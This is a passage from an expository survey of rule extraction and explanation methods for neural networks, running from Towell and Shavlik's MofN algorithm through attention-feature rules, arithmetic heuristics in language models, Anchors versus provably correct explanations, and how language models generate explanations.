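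Weights in a trained network are rarely exactly equal, so Towell and Shavlik's second algorithm, MofN, first makes them equal. One of their examples is a unit with seven incoming links, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. If its threshold is 11, MofN's six steps go as follows.

1. Group each unit's links by weight, merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This gives a group of three strong links and a group of four weak ones.
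2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight, here 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Remove the groups that make no difference. One strong link plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is not enough, and two strong links give 12.2, which is enough without any weak ones. The weak group therefore goes. MofN also runs the training examples through the network and removes any group whose signal never decides whether the unit is on.
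4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when the units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule about a weighted count. This unit is on if 6.1 × (the number of strong inputs present) is more than 11.
6. Remove the weights and thresholds from the rule where possible, which leaves "2 of the 3 strong inputs".

Step 6 sometimes needs several rules to describe one unit. For example, a unit that is on when 5.1 × (the number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (the number true of X, Y, Z) exceeds 10 needs three rules, because it turns on when at least two of the first group are true, when at least one of the first and two of the second are true, or when all three of the second are true. When a unit would need more than five rules, MofN leaves the rule in its weighted form. MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit,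 while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

### What the method takes for granted

The rules assume that each hidden unit is either on or off. A unit with an activation of 0.6 doesn't fit this assumption, because it sends 1.2 along a link of weight 2, while the rule counts that contribution as 2 or 0. Towell and Shavlik don't consider this much of a restriction, since a steeper activation curve pushes activations toward 0 or 1, and they steepen the curve in step 4. But that changes the network, so the rules describe the altered version more exactly than the original.

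Towell and Shavlik also assume that units keep their meaning during training. A rule that ends in "THEN hidden unit 7 is on" is useless to a reader who doesn't know what unit 7 stands for, so their KBANN system never starts from a random network. It turns existing rules from biology into a network in which many units begin as named concepts, with heavy links where the rules have conditions and light links elsewhere. Training then adjusts all the weights. The extracted rules keep the old names, which would be misleading if training had changed what the units respond to.

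Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that the units usually kept their original meanings. They add that when the original rules lack a concept the task needs, training tends to change an existing unit to represent it, which makes that unit's name misleading. A heart-disease network trained from random weights would have no named units to begin with. They list this dependence on a knowledge-based network among the method's main limitations.

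### Results on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested both algorithms on recognising promoters in a set of 106 DNA sequences and splice junctions in a set of 1,000. Splice junctions are the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out when making a protein. The biologists' rules classified poorly on their own and recognised none of the 53 promoters.

The MofN rules classified new promoter sequences about as accurately as the trained network did, and significantly better than SUBSET's rules or those of three methods that used no neural network. Nine MofN rules represented a network of 3,000 links, while SUBSET needed 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. Towell and Shavlik call their rules "somewhat murky", which is fair, since most of them still contain weights. But the rules did reveal that the network had learned to disregard a certain twist in the DNA helix, which the biologists' rules required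 and the extracted rules omit.

Fidelity, measured on the training examples, was high overall. It was much lower on the examples the network got wrong.

| Problem | Method | Fidelity | Fidelity where the network is right | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
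| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The networks made few mistakes on their training examples, so the last column is based on few cases, but the pattern is the same in all four rows. Someone who used the MofN rules to find out why the network misclassified a promoter would usually find that the rules classified it correctly.

On splice junctions, the MofN rules were slightly more accurate than the network on new sequences. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes overfitting, meaning patterns the network picked up from accidents in its training data. Many weak links can add up to a wrong answer, and MofN deletes them. They report that the rules had also been more accurate than the network on promoters in an earlier experiment, and that this advantage disappeared once they trained the network in a way that reduced overfitting. If they are right, the rules correct some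 of the network's errors by leaving out the weak links that cause them, and a hospital investigating a misdiagnosis would need to see those links too.

### Deeper networks

Most of the early decompositional methods could handle only one hidden layer. Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* extended the approach to several hidden layers with the DeepRED algorithm. DeepRED learns a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer's activations, then further trees that predict those activations from the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. It then merges the rules from these trees.

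DeepRED takes a lot of time and memory because it merges the rules from different layers. Suppose a rule has three conditions on hidden units, and any of four rules about the previous layer can satisfy each condition. Substituting them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and every further layer multiplies the number again. Some of Zilke's experiments ran out of memory or time.

ECLAIRE, the algorithm introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021), learns rules that predict the network's output directly from each hidden layer. It then takes a rule's whole condition, such as "unit 3 is above 0.5 and unit 8 is below 0.2", finds the training inputs that satisfy it, and learns a second tree that picks out those inputs from the raw data. Each path in that tree replaces the whole condition at once, so the numbers of rules add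 up instead of multiplying.

One test of rule extraction methods used ten random numbers between 0 and 1, where the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two numbers is above a half. Neither number helps predict the answer without the other, so a program that chooses one test at a time does badly. A decision tree trained on the network's outputs found no rules and had a fidelity of 53%. An updated version of DeepRED reached 88%, but with 9,150 rules on average. ECLAIRE reached 91% with 87 rules, and took four seconds where the updated DeepRED took six and a half minutes. Both did better than the decision tree because they used the hidden layers, which had already combined the two numbers.

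Using the network's internals doesn't always produce better rules. On letter recognition, a task with 26 possible answers, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 56% with 1,219 rules, compared with 60% and 468 rules for the tree fitted only to inputs and outputs. Even 87 rules is a lot for the number task, which two rules describe completely. Both algorithms also use trees fitted to sample inputs to link one layer to another. If age and peak heart rate are correlated in the samples, a tree can use age to predict a hidden unit that responds only to heart rate, so the earlier confusion between rule sets B and C can also occur inside the network.

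Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, convert some neural networks into decision trees with 100% fidelity. The conversion is exact if each unit's output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, as in many modern units. But each test in the tree combines several inputs, and the trees are larger than those from the approximate method in the same paper.

### Rules for attention heads

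Large language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, rather than a short list of yes-or-no inputs, and they keep a long list of activations for each token. In a transformer, an *attention head* brings information from earlier tokens into each token. It assigns weights that add up to 1 to the current token and all earlier ones, then passes on a weighted sum of information from them. To make the activations readable, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature responds to one recognisable property of the text.

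People usually work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most, which is slow and subjective. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules from the weights instead. They used GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with one dictionary for the activations that enter an attention head and another for those that leave it. Two scores connect an output feature u to the input features:

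value-score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attn-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

Here d_k is the direction of feature k on an earlier token, and d_q is that of feature q on the current token. The head's weight matrix W_V determines what information the head passes on, while its matrices W_Q and W_K determine where it attends. The value score measures how strongly k pushes the output feature up when the head attends to k. The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k.

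When both scores are positive, they give a *skip-gram rule*: if k appeared earlier and q is present now, the output feature is active. One feature in the first layer responds to sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its highest-scoring pair is "If", with a value score of 0.139, and "then", with an attention score of 0.132 towards "If". The extracted rule is "If … then", with any words in between.

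An *absence rule* arises when some other feature attracts attention but does not raise the output. For example, another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, through the rule "://" … "com". The token "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) and a value score slightly below zero. Because attention weights add up to 1, attention to "twitter" reduces attention to "://", and the feature stays inactive for Twitter addresses. A person reading the texts that activate this feature most would see web addresses but would be unlikely to notice that Twitter addresses were missing.

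Friedman and colleagues tested this kind of rule by taking texts that fitted a skip-gram rule and putting the distracting word in front of them one to four times. The output feature's average activation fell further with each copy. At least a quarter of the features in the first layer had a distractor, and the share grew in later layers.

*Counting rules* depend on how often something occurs. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of this type and did not extract them automatically.

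The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of q and k. The method keeps the 100 k's with the highest value scores and the 100 best q's for each k, then ranks those 10,000 pairs. The researchers tested the top-ranked skip-gram rules by using them to predict whether a feature would be active on a given text. Around 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well.

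The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it, so it contained few near misses such as Twitter addresses. The rules also explain one feature in terms of others. In the first layer the inputs correspond to actual tokens, but in later layers a rule may connect one unnamed feature to another. The rules do not cover the feed-forward layers in between. The number of rules is also discouraging. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with an output dictionary of 2,048 features, so 100 rules per feature would come to about 29 million rules for a model that was already small in 2019.

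### Arithmetic by many weak rules

A long list of rules might be a bad description of something simple. Arithmetic is a good test because it has short, correct procedures, such as the column-by-column addition with carrying that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, and did not find one.

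They gave the model prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and located the parts that mattered by swapping activations. They ran a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", stored one component's activation, inserted it into the first run and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The attention heads mostly copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The answer itself took shape in the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of the performance. (A *neuron* here is a single unit in a feed-forward layer.)

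Most of these neurons followed a recognisable pattern. One is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within some interval. Each adds a little to the score of the right answer, 158, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They automatically compared the activity of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation with a list of such patterns, and 91% matched at least one.

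Ablation supported the account. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several patterns. In another of the models, Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number picked at random from the important neurons reduced accuracy far less.

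The prompts the model got wrong had slightly more matching heuristic neurons than those it got right. But on the prompts it got wrong, these neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer, sometimes because a neuron that should have been active for the prompt wasn't.

The short rule "The model subtracts the second number from the first" is false as an account of how the model reaches its answers, even though it has perfect fidelity on every prompt the model gets right. It also can't be used to predict which prompts the model will get wrong. The faithful description is closer to one of MofN's weighted rules, but with thousands of conditions instead of the seven in Towell and Shavlik's example. Each condition is readable, but the answer depends on their sum, which nobody can work out in their head.

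The results depend on a list of patterns that Nikankin and colleagues chose themselves, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on a model. All four models also treated a number such as 226 as one token. A model that takes 2, 2 and 6 as separate tokens could more easily work column by column, and might have learned to. The results also don't cover arithmetic that a model works out in a written chain of thought, since these models had to answer immediately.

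### Rules for when a neuron matters

Nikankin and colleagues had to think of the patterns before they could look for them. MechaRule, the method presented in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, generates candidate patterns automatically. It starts with the model's answers to a large number of prompts. A second language model compares the successes with the failures and proposes yes-or-no properties that might separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". RuleSHAP then combines the properties into rules for when the model succeeds.

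Next, MechaRule searches for neurons that matter on the prompts a rule picks out and on comparable prompts outside it. Its "neurons" are single numbers in a feed-forward layer's output, not the units inside the layer. A quick estimate first produces a shortlist, which for one model contained 43,008 neurons. Ablating them one by one would be slow, so MechaRule ablates whole groups by replacing their activations with average values. If ablating a group clearly changes fewer than a fifth of the outcomes, MechaRule discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, repeating this until it reaches single neurons.

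In its last stage, MechaRule ablates each neuron it has located, one at a time, and records the prompts on which the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. RuleSHAP then learns a rule for each neuron that predicts which prompts are affected. The rule describes when the model depends on that neuron, and anyone with access to the model can check it by ablating the neuron on new prompts.

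The arithmetic experiments used every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 299 with the four basic operations, excluding zeros in division. A rule counted as good if its predictions on held-out prompts had a correlation of at least 0.70 with what happened, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Neurons located | Neurons with a good rule | Wrong answers that some ablation corrects |
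|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 11.7% |

In all three models, for every correct answer, there was at least one located neuron whose ablation alone made the answer wrong. This means little for GPT-J, which got only 2% of the prompts right. More surprisingly, the last column shows that ablating the right neuron corrected nearly three quarters of Qwen2-7B's mistakes. This fits the idea that many heuristics promote different answers, some of them wrong.

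The researchers found a good rule for 241 of the 485 arithmetic neurons, about half. Across all six of the paper's main runs, three of which concerned a different kind of behaviour, they found one for 399 of 1,749 neurons. They know that ablating the other neurons changes the answers, but they have no good rule for when. When they selected and scored the rules on all the available prompts instead of the held-out ones, only 41 of Qwen2-7B's 135 neurons passed, while GPT-J's count rose to 224. Even the good rules therefore need some caution, because a rule that holds in general should not depend so heavily on the prompts used to score it.

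The paper also tests whether the behavioural rules from the first stage help to find neurons. Deliberately scrambling the rules reduced the total over the six runs from 399 to 124. Replacing the rules with a grouping of prompts by the similarity of their activations reduced it only to 342. Sensible groups of prompts therefore help, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on describing the groups in words.

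The group search is fast because the effect of ablating a strong neuron usually still shows when MechaRule ablates hundreds of others with it. On one part of the Qwen2-7B arithmetic run, the researchers compared the search with ablating every shortlisted neuron separately. The search found all 48 neurons whose ablation broke at least half of the correct answers they were tested on, and 120 of the 160 whose ablation broke at least a fifth. It did far worse with neurons whose ablation corrected mistakes, finding 11 of 168. In a large group, the damage from ablating the other neurons can hide the improvement from ablating one.

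Findings also differ on where the arithmetic happens. Nikankin and colleagues, working mainly with Llama 3 8B, found that the answer forms in the second half of the model. In Qwen2-7B, 42 of the 50 strongest ablation effects were in two early layers, 3 and 4. The two teams not only used different models but also measured different things. Swapping activations and reading off the answer tends to pick out neurons close to the output, while ablation picks out any neuron the answer depends on. A neuron in layer 3 may only keep the numbers in a form that later layers can use. Replacing its activation would then ruin the subtraction even though the neuron does no subtraction. A rule such as "this neuron matters when the result is between 175 and 200" can therefore be accurate without showing what the neuron computes.

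## When an extracted rule is wrong, and rules that come with proofs

A fidelity score comes from a sample of inputs, so a rule with an excellent score can still fail on inputs outside the sample. If the model is small enough, a program can search all possible inputs for an exception. If there is none, the search proves that the rule holds for every input.

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method of the same name for explaining single predictions. It is still a common baseline, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The method looks for an *anchor*, a short condition, met by the input, under which the model's output almost always stays the same when the rest of the input changes. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad", which together virtually guarantee that the model classes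 a review as positive.

Two numbers describe an anchor A for an input x, where f is the model and z is a randomly altered input:

precision(A) = Prob[f(z) = f(x)], counting only the z that meet A

coverage(A) = Prob[z meets A]

For data in tables, Anchors makes each altered input by taking a real record and overwriting only the values that the condition mentions. Suppose the heart-disease network uses only peak heart rate and outputs "disease" below 130, and the records are those of the ten invented patients. To test "age over 60" as an anchor for patient 1, the method gives all ten patients an age over 60 but keeps their heart rates. Only five have a peak below 130, so the precision is 50%. For "peak heart rate below 130", the precision is 100% and the coverage is 50%. Anchors can therefore distinguish rule set B (heart rate below 130) from rule set C (age over 60).

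The search starts with an empty condition and adds one requirement at a time. At each step it keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and it stops once the estimates give enough confidence that the precision has reached a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. In theory the method then picks the anchor with the widest coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that in practice the software looks for the shortest anchor, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short conditions tend to apply more widely.

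A threshold of 95% lets one altered input in twenty get a different output, and the exceptions can all be of one kind. If 3% of patients take beta blockers and the network has a different cut-off for them, "peak heart rate below 130" could fail for every one of them and still count as an anchor. When one output is very common, even a rule with no conditions can pass. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) ran Anchors on a credit-card data set of this kind. The rules for classified cases had 0.19 conditions on average, so most of them had no conditions and explained nothing.

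### The pit viper and the toad

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checked Anchors' rules against every possible input. The models were boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees and pick the class with the highest total. The paper's smallest example classifies animals with seven trees, one per class, and each tree tests a single feature.

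| Class | Feature tested | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper's score | Toad's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
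| Mammal | Milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The pit viper's highest score is for "reptile". Anchors explained this output with the following rule:

IF no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins THEN reptile.

The toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the model classes it as an amphibian. The two animals differ in tail and venom, and the rule mentions neither. It does mention hair and teeth, which no tree tests and which therefore cannot affect the output. (Ignatiev and colleagues print the condition on teeth as "toothed" in one place and "not toothed" in another. For the same reason, it makes no difference to the model.)

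They then trained larger models, with 50 trees per class, on five data sets and checked the Anchors rule for every distinct record. When a rule had an exception, they repaired it by finding a set of conditions with no exceptions.

| Data | Features | Anchors rules with an exception | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |
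| Reoffending, North Carolina | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Income | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

LIME, which Gajcin and colleagues used on their judges, failed less often on the first four data sets and more often on the loan data (24% of the time). Ignatiev and colleagues helped LIME somewhat by giving it the number of conditions a correct explanation needed.

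These percentages give the share of rules with at least one exception, not how often the rules are wrong. A rule that held for all but one of a million possible records would count as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that their rules hold with high probability over altered versions of real records, and Ignatiev and colleagues themselves say it is not surprising that such rules fail when checked over the whole input space.

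Many of the exceptions may also be inputs that never occur. The search can combine almost any values, so it can produce a feathered animal that gives milk. A rule that fails only for that animal still works for real animals. The percentages count both these cases and real exceptions like the toad, so they are an upper limit on how many of the rules would fail in practice.

I think this reply shows that the 99% figures can't be used to judge Anchors in general, but it doesn't make the rules safe to rely on.

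A short rule can lead readers to assume that nothing else matters. On the German credit data, rules included an average of two of an applicant's 21 details, but guaranteeing the decision required nine. An applicant with an unusual combination of the other details could meet the rule and still get a different decision from the one it predicts.

### Explanations that come with a proof

The corrected rules are *abductive explanations*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input values that provably fixes the model's output. If the input is v and S is a set of its features, S must satisfy

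for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

and must stop satisfying it if any feature leaves S. Checking every smaller set would take far too long, but Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, explains why that is unnecessary. Fixing more values can never undo a guarantee, so it is enough to try removing each feature once.

The algorithm starts with all the input's values and uses a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a list of constraints or proves that none exists, to test each value in turn. The solver searches for an input that gets a different output when that value and those already dropped can change but the rest stay fixed. The algorithm keeps the value if the solver finds such an input and drops the value if the solver proves there is none.

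For the pit viper, only the seven features that the trees test need checking. Say the algorithm tries venom first. Without venom, the reptile score falls to −0.0445, which is still the highest while the other six values stay fixed, so venom goes. Next comes the tail. An animal with neither tail nor venom scores 0.0079 as an amphibian, so the tail stays. The other five values also stay, because each one blocks a high score for another class. The result is the rule that Ignatiev and colleagues report:

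IF no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail THEN reptile.

The explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features. If it tries the tail first, venom holds the reptile score at 0.0290, which beats 0.0079, so the algorithm removes the tail and keeps venom. Both explanations are minimal and have proofs, but someone who saw only the first would think that venom was irrelevant. An explanation can also be as short as one feature. For a bear, "gives milk" is enough, because no other class can reach the mammal score of 0.3615.

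Rorseth and colleagues' retention rules use the same idea, but their method can test the combinations of documents by running the model on them. A heart-disease network has continuous inputs, so nobody can list every possible patient, and the solver has to analyze the network's weights instead.

### What a proof costs

Computing an explanation for an input with n values takes n solver queries. For neural networks, each query is an NP-complete problem, and in practice the time an exact solver needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Finding the smallest abductive explanation is even harder.

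The difficulty comes from the units. In many modern networks, a unit's output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, so the solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each unit to record which side of the threshold it is on. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, timed explanations for heart-disease networks with 13 inputs and 16 units per layer. Explaining a fixed set of test patients took 9.65 seconds with two hidden layers, 69.5 seconds with three and 3,318 seconds (about 55 minutes) with four.

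Their remedy is to cut the range of up to three inputs in half and solve each part separately. Within a part, some units are always on or always off and no longer need a variable. This reduced the time for the four-layer network by 40% but increased it for the two-layer network.

Guaranteed explanations are much easier to compute for linear models, which decide from a single weighted sum. Fernandes and Rocha calculate how far each feature could move the sum towards a different decision if it changed. They hold fixed the features that could move it furthest, one after another, until the rest together can't change the decision. On heart disease data, this took under two milliseconds per patient, while Anchors took more than a second. For patients the model classified, the guaranteed explanations used about 7 of the 13 features, while those from Anchors used 2.6.

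Work on image classifiers has gone furthest in scaling proofs to larger networks. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shrink a network by merging units that behave alike, and they track the error this could introduce. Any set of pixels that guarantees the smaller network's output also guarantees the original's. If the smaller network is too rough to settle whether a set of pixels guarantees the output, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. This approach cut the time by 36% to 56% on three image collections, but an explanation still took about two minutes for a handwritten digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign.

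Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were provably sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of a set of small photographs. The point about impossible inputs is weaker here, because these guarantees cover only a small region around the original image. Any exception therefore differs only slightly from a real image, though the difference may still be one that no camera would produce.

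*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tests pixels in groups instead of one at a time. Two pixels may each leave the output unchanged when freed alone but change it when freed together, so FAME computes a limit on the combined effect of a whole group and frees the group if that limit is low enough. On one traffic-sign network, it took 7.4 seconds, compared with 185 for the previous best method, and its explanations were slightly smaller. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on the small photographs.

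The guarantee is narrow. In the main experiments, it covers changes of at most 0.05 to each pixel's value for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The explanations are also long, averaging 322 pixels for traffic signs. These results are far from a proof about a large language model, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that the verification tools their method depends on are still limited for state-of-the-art networks.

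### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Without a proof, people who study large models usually simplify part of the model and check that the simplified version gives the same outputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the agreement lasts when the data changes. (Dan Friedman later led the work on attention-feature rules.)

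Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. An attention head in the second layer finds the bracket that needs closing. They simplified the numbers that determine where this head attends, either by reducing them to a few dimensions or by sorting them into clusters and replacing each with its cluster's average. Researchers have long used clustering to extract state machines from recurrent networks.

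On bracket patterns that had appeared in training, a simplified version of the model with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. The simplified version seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the original needed for unfamiliar patterns. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the model could not generalise.

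A different simplification erred in the other direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original except on nesting deeper than any in training, where it did slightly better, so it would have made the model look more reliable than it was. The textbook machine that Adriaensen and Maene extracted for Parity had the same fault on long sequences.

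The researchers found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head that helps the model repeat earlier words, the simplified model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on unfamiliar programming languages. These figures cover only cases that the original got right. The researchers found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so new data does not always reveal a difference. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

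The same caution applies to fidelity figures. TREPAN's 94% fidelity on heart disease, for example, is evidence about patients like those in the data, so a hospital with older or sicker patients would have to measure fidelity again.

### Using a readable model from the start

A hospital could avoid these problems by using a model that people can understand instead of a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the solution is to design such models from the start, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. An understandable model's explanation is faithful because it is the model's own computation.

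In slides from 2021, Rudin gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. Rudin defines a black box as a formula that is either proprietary or too complicated to understand. An outsider who can't follow a formula can't easily spot a mistake in one of its inputs.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and adds in a 2020 talk summary that understanding a model helps people find its faults and make it more accurate. The heart-disease results partly support this view. Fernandes and Rocha's linear model was right about 85.6% of its 90 test patients, while Craven and Shavlik's network scored 84.5%. The two tests used different splits of the data, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that the network's complexity made it more accurate. The choice of readable model matters,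 since the C4.5 tree in Craven and Shavlik's experiment did much worse.

Marques-Silva objects that supposedly interpretable models don't give concise explanations either. A decision tree might test age first and then peak heart rate on both branches, predicting "disease" below 130 on each. The path for a 67-year-old would include "age over 60", although age made no difference. The linear model that needs 7 of 13 features to guarantee its output has a similar problem. This is a good reason to compute abductive explanations for readable models too, which is often quick, but a weaker reason to prefer a network, because its explanations are no shorter and much harder to prove.

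The strongest reply, from Ribeiro and colleagues, is that almost no interpretable rule-based system suits text or images, because the number of possible features is so large. Text has no predefined columns, as a patient's record does, and the word "not" can reverse the meaning of whatever follows it. Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that in other domains such systems may not be accurate enough.

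The evidence from language tasks mostly supports this reply, although little of it compares accuracy directly. The rules that Gajcin and colleagues extracted from two safety judges matched the judges poorly on XSTest, but those rules imitated an existing model, so they don't show how well a readable classifier trained for the task could do. Such a classifier might do well enough to be the better choice on narrow jobs, such as sorting messages into a few categories. No existing rule set or decision tree comes close to a language model at writing programs or answering open-ended questions.

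A hospital could combine the two by using a language model to turn a doctor's notes into a table, then using a short rule set to make the diagnosis from the table. Anyone could then check the diagnosis against the rules. But if the table recorded "chest pain on exertion" for a patient who had none, nobody could learn from the rules why it did, because the language model would have made that error.

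## How language models come to write explanations

If the hospital asked the language model why it recorded chest pain for a patient who had none, the model would give a fluent reply. It would write that reply the way it writes all text, by computing a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. MYCIN answered WHY by looking up the rules it had tried, but a language model keeps no readable record of that kind. How much the reply reveals about the model's reasoning depends on whether the explanation comes before or after the answer, and on what the model's training rewarded.

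### Answer first, text first, or both together

A system can produce an answer y and an explanation z for an input x in three ways, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes as follows ("~" means "drawn from" and "|" means "given"):

- answer first: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- text first: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)
- jointly: (z, y) ~ p(z, y | x)

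A chain of thought is a text-first explanation, meaning the model writes it before the answer. The formulas don't show what caused what, because a joint distribution can be factored in either order. We need causal diagrams to show causation. Text-first systems need two diagrams, one for when the question is still part of the input as the system produces the answer, and one for when it isn't.

| Arrangement | Causal diagram | What one can infer |
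|---|---|---|
| Answer first, separate explainer | input → answer → text, and input → text | The text had no effect on the answer |
| Text first, question hidden | input → text → answer | Whatever affected the answer passed through the text |
| Text first, question visible | input → text → answer, and input → answer | The text may have affected the answer |
| Joint, shared internal states | input → internal states → answer, and internal states → text | The text may contain information about the decision |

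The 2020 paper *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* describes a separate predictor and explainer as completely independent. A clinic using such a system could delete every explanation without changing any diagnosis. If one model gives the diagnosis and then explains it, the explanation also comes too late to influence the diagnosis. But the model's attention heads can draw on activations from the diagnosis while it writes the explanation, so those activations could inform the explanation.

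Hiding the question gives the strongest guarantee that a model uses the rationale, but it makes some tasks very awkward. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The human rationale is that this usually indicates a good time. A model that sees only this rationale and the options (have fun, tasty, indigestion) has to guess the question. Showing the question as well raised accuracy from 85% to 90% on one version of the data and from 69% to 81% on another, but it also lets a model ignore the rationale.

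Even with the question hidden, the diagram doesn't show why the model wrote that particular text. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model that writes its explanation before its answer must implicitly predict the answer before it can write a reason for it. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) argues for generating the answer first, although explaining first sounds more natural.

### Captions for birds and a voice for Frogger

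In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and gives a reason. For example, it might call a bird a western grebe because of its long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye. They distinguish *introspection* explanations, which describe how a model reaches its output, from *justification* explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts.

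An image classifier first picks one of 200 species. A recurrent network then receives the image's features and the species, and writes a sentence word by word. Its training minimises

L_R − λ · E[p(C | sentence)]

L_R is the penalty for failing to predict the words of a person's description of the photograph. C is the correct species, and p(C | sentence) is the probability that a separate text classifier assigns to that species from the generated sentence alone. E is an average over generated sentences, and λ sets the weight of this second term. The network does well if its sentences sound like human descriptions and identify the species.

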